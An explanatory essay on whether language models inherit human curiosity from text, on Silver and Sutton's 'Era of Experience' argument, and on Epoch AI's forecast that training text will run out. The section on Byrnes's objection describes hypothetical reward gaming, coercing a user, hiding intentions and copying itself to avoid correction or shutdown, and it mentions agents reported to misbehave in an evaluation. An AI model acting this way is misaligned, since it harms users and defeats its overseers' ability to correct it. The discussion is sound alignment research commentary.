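# Human text as inherited curiosity, and the era-of-experience argument

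## How human text records exploration, and what borrowed curiosity would mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time. Developers make one chiefly by training it on a corpus, an enormous collection of books, scientific papers, encyclopaedias, computer code and web forum arguments. People wrote most of this text, and much of it reports what someone learned by observing, measuring or experimenting. A model can therefore state the boiling point of ethanol without ever having measured it. Whether it has also inherited any of the curiosity that led people to measure boiling points is a separate question, and a practical dispute depends partly on the answer. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers on learning by trial and error, argued in 2025 that the useful supply of such inherited material is running out and that further progress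 must come from agents that learn from their own experience.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position in the corpus the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training program checks how much it gave to the token that the human author actually wrote. The penalty, or loss, is the average of the negative logarithm of that probability:

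$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. Suppose the word after "she put the kettle on to make some" is "tea". A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 at that position. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to lower the average loss. The model doesn't choose the text or act on the world during training, and every token it learns to predict is one that somebody already chose to write.

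In reinforcement learning (RL), the learner makes its own data. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes the standard parts: the states of the world as the learner senses them (its observations), the actions it can take, a reward function that assigns a number to states and actions, a policy that determines which action to take in each state, and a learning rule that changes the policy to increase later reward. For example, a program that runs a greenhouse heater might observe the temperature, switch the heater on or off, and receive one point for every hour between 18 and 24 degrees. At first it switches at random. Turning the heater on at 15 degrees tends to precede points and turning it on at 26 degrees does not, so the policy shifts toward heating when the greenhouse is cold. The program's experience is the record of what it did and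 what followed. A person wrote the rule for awarding points, but the program received no examples of correct switching.

### Exploration and curiosity

A learner that only repeats what has earned the most reward so far can miss something better. If the greenhouse has a second heater that the program has never used, trying it for a night may lose a few points but may also reveal a cheaper way to earn them. Exploration means choosing an action for the information it brings, not only for its expected reward. *Active learning and decision making*, an editorial introducing research on how brains seek information, describes the same trade-off, in which one gives up a valuable action for a while to learn about more uncertain options that might turn out to be better. The editorial describes a range of such behavior, from turning one's eyes towards something to scientific research.

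Curiosity is narrower than exploration. It is a motive to learn, or to reduce one's own uncertainty, for its own sake. The greenhouse program explores without curiosity, since it tries the second heater only for the points that may follow. Psychologists call motives intrinsic when the activity is done for its own sake and extrinsic when it is a means to something else. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, warn against reading "intrinsic" as "internal". A child who does her homework thoroughly because she dreams of a certain job has an internal motivation, but it is extrinsic because the homework is a means to the job. Her motivation would be intrinsic if she did the homework for the pleasure of finding things out.

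Researchers have seen the difference in animals. In an experiment that Oudeyer and colleagues recount, monkeys had an even chance of a large or a small reward on each trial. Before the reward came, they could look at a cue that revealed its size or at one that revealed nothing. Their choice had no effect on the reward, but they came to prefer the informative cue. In a later experiment, they accepted slightly less juice to see it.

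To build something similar into a machine, engineers use an intrinsic reward, a reward that depends on the learner's own state, such as its surprise or its progress in learning. Rewarding surprise alone has an obvious flaw. The movement of a leaf in the wind stays unpredictable however long one watches, so a learner that collects points for prediction errors could watch it for ever. Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal of 1991, in a lightly simplified form of the notation that Oudeyer and Kaplan use, rewards the fall in error:

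$$r_t = E_t - E'_t$$

$E_t$ is the learner's error in predicting some situation, and $E'_t$ is its error about the same situation just after it has learned from the outcome. Oudeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with an infant, though the numbers here are invented. She moves her arm, misjudges where her hand will go by 10 centimetres, and after adjusting would misjudge it by 7, so the reward is 3. She gets no reward for predicting whether the wall will move, because her error was already zero, or for predicting the colour of the next car to pass the window, because her error is as large after seeing the car as before.

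The learner has to compare its errors within the same situation, because otherwise turning from the leaf to a blank white wall would count as progress. One remedy is to group similar situations and track the average error in each group. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that worked this way on an infant's play mat, with a toy elephant it could bite and a hanging toy it could hit. It began with random movements, then tried many different actions on the objects, and later concentrated on the actions that worked on particular objects. Engineers supplied the toys and the repertoire of movements, but the order in which the robot learned depended on where its errors were shrinking.

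### What the written record leaves out

Pretraining gives a model the benefit of exploration that other people have already done, but it mostly passes on the results. A textbook gives a liquid's boiling point and omits the measurement that failed because the flask leaked, and an attempt that nobody wrote down adds no term to the training loss.

It is hard to count how much goes missing, for the same reason. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits got around this by tracing 221 studies conducted between 2002 and 2012, including those that never led to a paper. All came from an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. The data supported all or most of the hypotheses in 41% of the studies (strong results) and did not support them in 22% (null results), while the rest were mixed. About 60% of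 the strong results were published, compared with 20% of the null ones. On these rounded figures, strong results outnumbered null results by a little under two to one among all the experiments, but by between five and six to one among those published.

Null results went unpublished mainly because researchers never wrote them up, not because journal editors rejected them. Researchers left 65% of the null results unwritten, and among the studies they did write up, the strength of the result made no significant difference to publication. Franco and colleagues also had 26 detailed emails from researchers who had left a null result unwritten. Fifteen believed that such a result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had given it a low priority and turned to other projects. Two whose studies "didn't work out" later published papers supporting their original hypotheses,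 using smaller and less representative samples. A model trained on the published literature would learn from those two later papers but not from the null results that preceded them.

Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025), in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, examined later projects in the same programme and found that scholars still leave null results unwritten, though much less often than in the decade before. Outside survey research, *Reporting all results efficiently* cites an assessment that 50 to 80% of projects funded by two American health agencies lead to no publication. Projects can go unpublished for many reasons besides a null result, so that range is at best an upper limit on unpublished failures.

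All of these counts cover results and projects, not the questions a researcher considered and dropped or the doubt before a choice. The argument that these are missing from the record rests on how people write. A paper usually opens with the question already settled and presents the route that worked. Bug reports, forum threads and laboratory blogs on the web preserve some of the rest, so "under-recorded" is safer than "absent".

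### Answers, habits and motives

The claim that a language model inherits human curiosity can mean three things. The weakest is that the model inherits answers, which hardly anyone disputes, though the answers reflect the slant of the published record. A stronger version is that it inherits habits of asking questions and a sense of which questions are interesting. The strongest is that it has a motive of its own, so that not knowing something leads it to act to find out.

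The evidence on habits is mixed. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned on human questions, which means they were trained further on a smaller, more specific collection. Two people evaluated one round of conversation. The question rate was 75% for models in which only a small added component was trained and 20% for those in which all the weights were retrained. Models that were only given an instruction asked nothing. Because the rate varied so much with the method of fine-tuning, the questioning looks more like a learned manner of speaking than a need to know.

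*What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) sorted the questions that assistants asked users in four collections of conversations. In one collection, people had written the assistant's side. Between 17 and 28% of the questions invited explanation, reflection or alternatives ("What else might explain this?"). Many of the others asked for missing details or offered to continue. The paper uses "model curiosity" only for observable behaviour and attributes no inner state to the models, so its finding is about habits and doesn't address motives.

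A sense of what is interesting should also show in choices. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a game where the player chooses which of six potions to learn to brew. The people were not paid for learning recipes or warned of the test at the end, so they were largely learning for its own sake. They explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe that worked and kept repeating it or performed surprisingly poorly, and separate runs of the same model were much alike. The main comparison used 2025 models in a single small game, but it suggests that models learn the form of a curious question from text more reliably than they learn the pattern of choices that goes with curiosity in people.

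A model could acquire the answers and habits of curious people without the motive behind them. If a developer trained a model on a million transcripts of medical consultations, it would learn diagnoses. It would also learn which symptoms call for a follow-up question, such as "Does it spread to your arm?" after a patient mentions chest pain. The doctor asked that question because she did not know the answer and the reply would change what she did. But the model's loss on the question depends only on the question's words and the text before them, so it would be the same if the transcript broke off before the patient replied.

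This argument is about the training objective, and it does not prove that nothing like a motive could form during training. To predict curious people well, a model might have to represent what they do not yet know. A model in use also has the patient's reply in its context (the text it is working from), which improves its predictions. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that present agents built on language models explore by chance variation, because the weights stay fixed during use and only the input changes. It grants that learning from context can count as prediction that improves through interaction, but objects that the agent does not choose its actions by where it expects its predictions to improve, and that the improvement disappears with the context. Schmidhuber is a co-author, and the paper's standard for curiosity is close to the one his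 formula sets. A definition based on outward behaviour would set a lower standard. For systems whose workings nobody can inspect, the paper claims only that no one has demonstrated curiosity.

### Four questions for the cases

The cases in the following sections range from board games to language models that write proofs. The same four questions apply to each of them:

1. Who chose what to try?
2. Where did the feedback come from?
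3. Did the learner's own uncertainty change what it did next?
4. How much came from human text?

In pretraining, the writers and whoever assembled the corpus chose what to try. The robot on the play mat chose for itself, within the movements its engineers had given it. Many systems lie in between. Amayuelas and colleagues point to AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs step by step towards a higher score. It picks its own candidate programs, but people set the problem and the scoring rule.

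Feedback may come from a person's judgement, a stored correct answer, the environment or the learner's own state. Its source is worth checking even when a method has "curiosity" in its name. In Curiosity-Driven Exploration, a training method for language models, a response earns a bonus when the model assigns it a low probability. Amayuelas and colleagues object that this bonus encourages varied output but does not measure whether the model has learned how anything outside it behaves.

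The question about uncertainty separates agents that merely try many things from those that use what they don't know to choose what to try. Amayuelas and colleagues imagine two agents investigating a new material. One generates a variety of hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and lists the failures. The other works out what each experiment should show under each of several competing hypotheses, then runs the one it expects to be most informative.

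Agents often fail to meet a more modest requirement, that a discovery affect their behaviour at all. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In over 90% of runs on AppWorld, a set of everyday digital chores, agents saw the description of a command that returns the full solution, but they used it in fewer than 7%. On a set of software repairs, agents with only a basic command line used the planted solution about twice as often as agents that also had a dedicated editing tool. An aversion to shortcuts learned in training would not easily explain that difference.

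The contribution of human text is the hardest to measure because pretraining comes first in most current systems. An agent that correctly predicts the outcome of an experiment may have learned from the previous ten experiments or from a pretraining corpus that contained the result. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a control in which one agent receives a set of observations, a second agent does not, and both then predict outcomes that neither has seen. If the first agent learned from the observations, its error should fall by more than the second's.

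## The argument of "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, April 2025) divides the recent history of AI into periods according to what programs learned from. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning programs mastered board games and video games by playing them, but the methods did not carry over to problems without a simulator and a clear score. In the era of human data that followed, most of the field moved to language models, which could write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. Silver and Sutton think this move lost an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself. They expect a third period to combine that ability with the breadth of language models.

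Both men helped develop the methods they predict will return. Silver worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing programs, and Sutton introduced temporal-difference learning, a way of estimating future reward, in 1988. Their paper reports no new experiments. As Crouse (2025) noted in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, it is a chapter for an MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*. Sutton presented its argument at a conference in Edmonton in 2025. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes the presentation as his first large public talk since he received the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science.

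### The premises

Silver and Sutton do not number their premises, but the argument runs as follows:

1. Training a model to imitate people can make it competent at many things. It has not made any model superhuman across many important subjects, and it probably cannot.
2. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will.
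3. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people now understand, so existing human data cannot contain them.
4. A fixed procedure for making synthetic data (training examples that a program produces) stops helping once the model has outgrown it.
5. Further progress therefore needs data that improves as the agent does, and agents can generate such data by acting in an environment and learning from what follows.

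Silver and Sutton qualify their first premise by putting "likely" before "cannot". They later drop this qualification when discussing language models that developers train further with human ratings, writing that "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge".

The claim that good human data is running out depends on what counts as good. Silver and Sutton mean data that can still improve a strong agent, so the supply can shrink even as the total amount of text grows. An early language model would have learned something from a clear introduction to algebra, but a model that already solves olympiad problems would learn little from it. Other researchers have estimated how much text is left, but Silver and Sutton cite no figure for the remaining supply or for their claim that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing".

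A fixed procedure for generating data stops helping a model once the model has mastered what it produces. Suppose a developer writes a program that produces long-division exercises of up to six digits. Once a model gets nearly all of them right, its loss on them is close to zero and more exercises change almost nothing. The developer could have the program set harder problems whenever the model improves, but then the procedure is no longer fixed. If the model sets its own problems and a checker marks the answers, the results arguably already count as experience, which Silver and Sutton define as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. The fourth premise is hard to dispute partly because the word "static" excludes the most obvious counterexamples.

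The last step is weaker than it looks. Silver and Sutton write that experience can supply data that improves with the agent, but this doesn't show that nothing else can. Acting in an environment doesn't guarantee better data either. A delivery robot that takes the same adequate route every day for years will learn very little after the first week. Its data improves only if it sometimes tries streets whose traffic it doesn't know, so the premise holds only for agents that explore.

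### Supply and ceiling

These premises contain two arguments, which Silver and Sutton put into a single paragraph, but either could be right without the other. The supply argument is that the useful human data is nearly used up. The ceiling argument is that learning from human data cannot lead beyond human knowledge, however much data there is.

If only the supply argument is right, a model trained on ten times as much good text would surpass people, and the only obstacle is that nobody has that much. Developers could address the shortage without turning to experience. They could pay experts to write, digitise archives, or look for a training method that gets more out of each page.

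An endless library of astronomy written before the telescope would illustrate the ceiling argument on its own. A model could train on it forever without learning that Jupiter has moons, because none of the writers had seen them. More text of the same kind would not help, so a person or machine would have to observe Jupiter.

The two arguments also differ in what evidence would count against them. Finding a large untapped store of good text would weaken the supply argument but not the ceiling argument. A model that learned only from human data and then made discoveries no person had made would refute the ceiling argument, whether or not the supply of text was running out.

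Silver and Sutton see human ratings, like imitation, as a limit on what an agent can learn. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. An agent trained this way, they argue, cannot discover better strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. But people can often recognise a solution that they could not have found. Someone stuck on a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. Where checking is much easier than solving, a model could far exceed what its raters can produce before it reached the limit of what they can judge.

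### Whether text can lead beyond what its writers knew

Silver and Sutton support the ceiling argument by imagining an agent trained on the human reasoning of earlier times. It might have explained a physical problem by spirits in things (animism) 5,000 years ago, by the will of a god 1,000 years ago, by Newtonian mechanics 300 years ago and by quantum mechanics 50 years ago. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results. Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent that cannot do the same will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

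The example is persuasive about the early steps, since it is hard to believe that practice in predicting animist texts would ever yield Newton's laws. But a person can draw a new conclusion from someone else's observations. Johannes Kepler worked out that Mars moves in an ellipse largely from measurements that Tycho Brahe had already recorded. The third premise establishes only that nobody has written a given idea down, whereas the ceiling argument requires that nobody could work it out from what is written down.

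A well-documented case from medicine shows how far apart the two can be. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, argued in print that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder in which blood stops flowing to the fingers and toes, typically in the cold. He reached this idea by reading, and *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later tool for finding such connections, retraces his steps. Swanson found a few reports that patients with Raynaud's have unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. He then searched for articles that discussed those properties of blood but did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes a parallel link through platelets, the cells that clump together to form clots. Platelets clump more readily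 in patients with Raynaud's, and a fatty acid in fish oil reduces the clumping.

In a 1987 follow-up, Swanson compared 25 articles on fish oil and blood with 34 on blood and Raynaud's, and found no citations linking the two groups. He coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for such cases, which *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains as published knowledge buried in fields whose researchers are unaware of one another. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson wrote that nobody had proposed the hypothesis before and that a clinical trial now supported it.

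*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) describes that trial, in which the researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to fish-oil or olive-oil capsules and timed with a stopwatch how soon cold stopped the blood flow in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. Among patients with the primary form of the condition, which has no other disease behind it, five of the 11 who took fish oil no longer had an attack when exposed to cold at a later visit, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. The researchers found no such benefit in the secondary form, which accompanies another disease.

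Swanson's case counts against the third premise as a general rule, because he found a new and useful idea by reading existing text, without an experiment. But reading didn't establish whether the idea was true. It took tests on patients to find that fish oil worked in one form of the disease and not the other, a difference that the chain of reasoning from viscosity to fish oil gave no reason to expect.

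There is also the problem of choosing which idea to test. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, built a network of 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other items from almost 12.9 million medical records, and joined two items whenever they appeared in the same record. He measured how informative a joint appearance was by

$$M(A,B)=\frac{P_{AB}}{P_A\,P_B}$$

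where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the shares of records that mention each item and $P_{AB}$ is the share that mention both. If each item appears in 10% of records and the two appear together in 1%, then $M$ is 1 and neither says anything about the other. For items that never appear together, Wren looked at the items linked to both. He took the smaller of the two $M$ values for each intermediate, on the principle that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link, and averaged the results.

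Indirect links are so common that almost everything connects to almost everything else. When Wren ranked the items related to Raynaud's by the number of shared intermediates, fish oil came 1,025th. His own measure ranked it 1,512th. The lists included known relationships as well as new ones, and few researchers had followed up the fish-oil finding, which lowered its score. Even so, a program working down either list would have had more than a thousand other candidates to consider first. Swanson worked from public information, but he used his own judgement to decide which pieces belonged together.

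In mathematics, unlike medicine, a new theorem follows from axioms that are already written down, and a program can check the proof without measuring anything. Silver and Sutton count working with such a checker as experience, and their early example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that learned largely by attempting proofs. On this broad definition, a learner can gain experience without observing anything new in the physical world. The ceiling in mathematics would then come from training by imitation, since the written axioms already imply more theorems than anyone has proved.

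### Four features of the proposed agents

Silver and Sutton expect the new agents to differ from the language models of early 2025 in four ways. An assistant that looks after a user's health illustrates all of them.

Such a health assistant would learn from a single long stream of experience, following the user's sleep, activity and diet for months through wearable devices and adjusting its guidance as trends appeared. A chatbot of the time typically answered a question about sleep and carried little or nothing over to the next conversation. The health assistant could also recommend something that is hard at first but benefits the user later, such as a training plan that leaves her tired for the first two weeks.

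An agent's actions and observations would not be limited to conversation. It could get a user's heart rate from a wearable device without the user having to report it. Silver and Sutton point to prototype agents that operate a computer through the same screen and controls as a person, and to agents that run code and observe the results. They argue that this wider range of actions and observations lets an agent explore the world and find strategies that might never occur to a human.

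Its rewards would be grounded, meaning that they come from consequences in the environment. In RLHF, an expert might judge the assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. A grounded reward would instead combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity after she has acted on the advice. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting how tired they feel after exercise or whether a headache has eased. Saying "this is a good recipe" is a grounded reward if the speaker has eaten the cake, but prejudgement if the speaker is a cook who has only read the recipe. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton write that "experience and human data are not exact opposites", and give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, though that experience includes people.

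The fourth feature is reasoning that need not resemble human thought. Language models in 2025 mostly reasoned by writing out steps in words, often after training on human examples of such steps. Silver and Sutton think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thinking, and they expect agents to discover others through experience. They also suggest giving an agent a world model, a component that predicts the results of the agent's actions. Before recommending a local gym or a health podcast, the assistant would predict how each might change the user's heart rate and sleep, and what she might say next. When the predictions proved wrong, it would correct the world model.

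The argument relies on a broad definition of learning. In another footnote, Silver and Sutton allow an agent to adapt "by any means", including changes in its context while its weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues object that such learning disappears with the context. An assistant that kept its context for years would partly answer this objection, but it would still have to choose actions based on what it could learn from them.

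### The small part played by curiosity

The word "curiosity" appears once in the paper, in a sentence about earlier RL research. Silver and Sutton recall exploration techniques "driven by optimism or curiosity" that helped agents find creative behaviour and avoid getting stuck in poor routines. An optimistic learner assumes an untried action is good until it has tried it. They explain that language models made such techniques less necessary because "strong priors from human data reduced the reliance on exploration".

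A model's prior is how likely it is to take each action before it learns from the results of its own actions. If a user wants to lower her resting heart rate, a pretrained model is already more likely to suggest exercise than repainting the kitchen, so RL can begin from sensible attempts. A learner without that prior would have to discover that paint has no effect. Silver and Sutton don't deny that the prior avoids a great deal of trial and error. They complain that the field has "thrown out the baby with the bathwater", since a prior that rules out silly actions can also rule out good ones that no writer thought of. They call for new methods of exploring the real world that find behaviour "radically different from human priors", but they do not describe one.

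The paper answers two of the four questions fairly clearly. Its agents would choose their own actions, and their feedback would come from measured consequences. The paper is vaguer about the share of human text, because experience could become the "dominant medium of improvement" even if agents were first pretrained on human text. Even AlphaProof began with human proofs.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton say almost nothing about whether the agent's uncertainty would affect what it does next. Schmidhuber's 1991 formula could make it do so, by rewarding the agent for learning whenever its world model's prediction errors fall. The health assistant might then propose a week of earlier dinners because it cannot yet predict how they would affect the user's sleep. But Silver and Sutton use the errors only to correct the model, and do not propose rewarding the agent for reducing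 them.

### Rewards at two levels

Once an agent has access to the world's measurements, somebody has to decide which ones it should pursue. Silver and Sutton list more than twenty possibilities, including profit, exam results, hunger, energy consumption and "likes". They mention their 2021 argument, made with two colleagues, that even one signal might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because achieving a simple goal in a complicated world can require many skills. But a user who wants to get fitter does not want an agent that increases her step count at the expense of everything else, so the designers need some way to steer it.

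Their sketch has two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise a reward computed from measured signals. At the upper level, feedback from the user changes how the reward function selects and combines those signals. The reward function would be a neural network that takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment and puts out a single number. Silver and Sutton give no equations, but with a weighted sum in place of the network the idea looks like this:

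$$r_\theta(t)=\sum_i \theta_i\,g_i(t), \qquad \theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[U(\pi_\theta)\right]$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is one of the measured signals at time $t$, $\theta_i$ is its weight, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that collects the most reward $r_\theta$ over time. $U$ is the user's feedback when the agent follows that policy. The agent learns $\pi_\theta$ for the current weights, and the upper level optimizes the weights to find those whose policy gets the best user feedback.

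Suppose the health assistant starts with one point for every thousand steps and one for every hour of sleep. The user walks 6,000 steps a day and sleeps eight hours, which makes 14 points. The assistant finds that a late-evening walk raises her total to 10,000 steps but cuts her sleep to six hours. That makes 16 points, so it recommends the walk. After a week she reports that she is exhausted, and the upper level raises the weight on sleep to three. The old routine now earns 30 points and the late walk 28, so the assistant drops the walk. It also stops suggesting late films and early alarms whose benefits don't make up for the lost sleep, without asking her about each one. Silver and Sutton mean this kind of effect when they write that a small amount of human data may support a large amount of autonomous learning.

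"Welcome to the Era of Experience" describes this arrangement differently in a footnote. The user's feedback can be the agent's one overall reward, and the agent then constructs an "intrinsic" reward from heart rate and sleep to help it earn that feedback. But the agent would try to improve the user's sleep only as a means of satisfying the user, so its motive would be extrinsic in Oudeyer and Kaplan's terms.

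### Byrnes's objection

Silver and Sutton offer the two-level scheme as a way to steer a general-purpose agent reliably towards whatever its user wants. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the scheme would not do this. Byrnes works full-time on how to give RL agents goals that are safe for people, and he agrees with them that powerful AI will come from agents like these. But he denies that anyone yet knows how to make such an agent care about human welfare.

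Part of Byrnes's objection concerns specification gaming, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend. In the video game *Coast Runners*, a boat collected points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race. Byrnes argues that if the health assistant's reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the assistant could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward counts sleep, it could drug the user. A sufficiently powerful agent could force her to exercise forever and prevent her from switching it off. Adding the user's feedback to the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could threaten her to get better feedback.

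For the same reason, Byrnes doesn't think the upper level solves the problem. He imagines a system that picks weights for a hundred measured signals. If every combination would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help, and he calls the set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He offers examples rather than a proof that every combination is dangerous, and he challenges readers to write down a reward function, saying he will explain how an agent could game it. He also admits that the paper's description is brief and that he may have misread the scheme.

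Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure that can happen even when the reward is well chosen. Many RL agents evaluate a plan with a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward the plan will bring. The reward itself arrives only after the agent has acted. The estimate and the reward tend to agree in familiar situations because past rewards have shaped the estimate, but an original plan takes the agent into unfamiliar situations, where the two may differ. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because she judges taking it to be a bad plan, even though her brain would reward her for it. Some people with an addiction go further and take medicine that blocks the pleasure, in effect editing their own reward function. This is admirable in a person, but a programmer who hoped to control an agent through its reward would not want the agent to do the same.

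Programmers deal with both problems today by trial and error. They train an agent, and if they dislike what it does, they switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work well for some time and make companies a lot of money, but he argues that it will stop working once an agent plans well enough to treat its programmers as an obstacle. An agent that expects correction could hide its intentions or copy itself to another computer before the programmers make the update that would have fixed its values. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reported on agents that misbehaved during an evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how its scorer worked.

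Byrnes also argues that pretraining turns observations of people directly into behaviour, because a model that has learned to predict what a person would write next can write it. A language model therefore picks up much of the ordinary decency in human text, and Byrnes takes the friendliness of such models as some evidence of how they will behave. An agent that learns almost everything from reward would also observe decent people, but would only gain information about how they act. Unless its reward function made kindness worth pursuing for its own sake, it would be kind only when kindness led to reward. On this view, human data supplies norms as well as knowledge, and an agent that stopped using human data could lose both. How much it would lose depends on how much of its behaviour still comes from pretraining, which Silver and Sutton leave open.

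One of the solutions he considers is a reward that covers only the next hour. This would give the agent less reason to seize control, but it would also give up the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, since human brains produce people who are both capable and kind, but nobody knows how to write it.

### The paper's safety claims and the replies to Byrnes

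Silver and Sutton warn that an agent acting by itself for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. They also give three reasons why experience could make AI safer in some respects.

An agent that keeps learning can adjust when the world changes, such as when hardware fails or a pandemic begins, and it could notice that its behaviour distresses people and stop. People could also correct a bad reward function step by step. If an agent told to make paperclips began to consume the Earth's resources, its reward function would change in response to signs of human concern before it finished, although Silver and Sutton concede that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". The need for physical experience may also slow AI self-improvement, because such experience takes time to gain. A new drug,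 for example, still needs trials in patients.

The brake on speed applies to drug development but much less to software, where an agent can run code and see the result in seconds. The claims about distress and correction depend on whether an agent will let people correct it, which Byrnes disputes. On a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said a system that understood people's distress signals would move away from making paperclips as soon as this upset them. He also said that he did not claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research.

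In one of several objections to Byrnes's post, a reader suggested that a defender of Silver might say the sketch is not sufficient, but researchers will have time to improve it before any agent can do irreversible harm. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the problem can be solved until someone solves it. On this defence, safety is an ordinary engineering problem, in which people can survive early failures and learn from them. Another reader remarked that AI companies keep releasing unsafe systems without learning from the failures.

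One commenter made a more technical criticism, that Byrnes had chosen the wrong examples. The commenter argued that human feedback would fix the paint shaker because an agent would form its values while it was still too weak to force anyone's approval. The greater danger, in the commenter's view, was that the agent would learn some odd stand-in for what its trainers wanted, which would fail in new situations. Byrnes answered with an example from chess. A program learns early that losing its queen is bad, but a strong program can still discover the queen sacrifice. He expects a capable RL agent to keep exploring in the same way and eventually find strategies that its early training had made unattractive. If he is right, the exploration that Silver and Sutton want for discovery would also lead an agent to the loopholes in its reward.

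The longest exchange was about whether specification gaming would limit the agents' abilities as well as make them less safe. One commenter pointed out that AlphaZero could learn for as long as its makers liked because the rules of a board game leave almost no way to cheat the score. An agent rewarded for research, however, might learn to produce papers that look good but are wrong. It would then never become a good researcher, so companies would have to solve the problem before they could build anything dangerous. Byrnes thought a reward button would be an easy short-term fix. The agent's owner would press it only when she was sure the work had succeeded, for example when the money had been in her account for some time. The commenter objected that waiting for human verdicts would lose most of the value of automation. Byrnes replied that the agent could do the whole job alone and be judged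 only at the end. He accepted, though, that the button would not work for research on AI safety itself, where the owner might reward a convincing but mistaken argument.

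## The forecast that human text will run out

Silver and Sutton gave no figure for how much useful human data is left. The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI development. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. They were 80% confident that language models would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. It is now late 2026, near the start of that range, so there is a little evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

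### How Epoch AI counted the text

The count starts with the indexed web, the part that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion pages. In Common Crawl, a free archive from which developers build most open training sets, an average page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying these gives

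$$250\text{ billion pages}\times\frac{7{,}000\text{ bytes per page}}{4\text{ bytes per token}}\approx 440\text{ trillion tokens}$$

None of these numbers is known exactly, so the researchers repeated the calculation many times, drawing each one at random from a plausible range. The median result was 510 trillion tokens. The 95% interval is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mostly because the number of pages is uncertain.

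They also estimated the amount of text from the number of internet users instead of the number of web pages. From the user statistics of large platforms, they estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Scaling this by the number of internet users in each year and adding up the years gives about 3,100 trillion tokens. That total includes private messages and closed platforms, so it is an upper limit on the size of the indexed web.

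Much of the raw text is useless for training. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, a model did best when trained on a tenth of the original Common Crawl text, and the rest seemed to add nothing. They concluded that after removing duplicates, developers can keep between 10% and 40% of web text and lose little by discarding the rest.

The last adjustment is for repetition. A training run can go through the same text several times, and each pass is called an epoch. Work by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023 implied that the maximum benefit of repetition is equivalent to having 3 to 15 times as much fresh text. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take far more epochs than developers normally use.

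If we take rough middle values of 20% for the usable share of the text and 3 for the effect of reusing it, 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 is 306 trillion tokens. This is close to the published figure of 300 trillion, which has a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. On these middle values, only about 100 trillion tokens are distinct, usable text. The 300 trillion already assumes that developers will reuse that text, so multiplying it by four passes would count the repetition twice.

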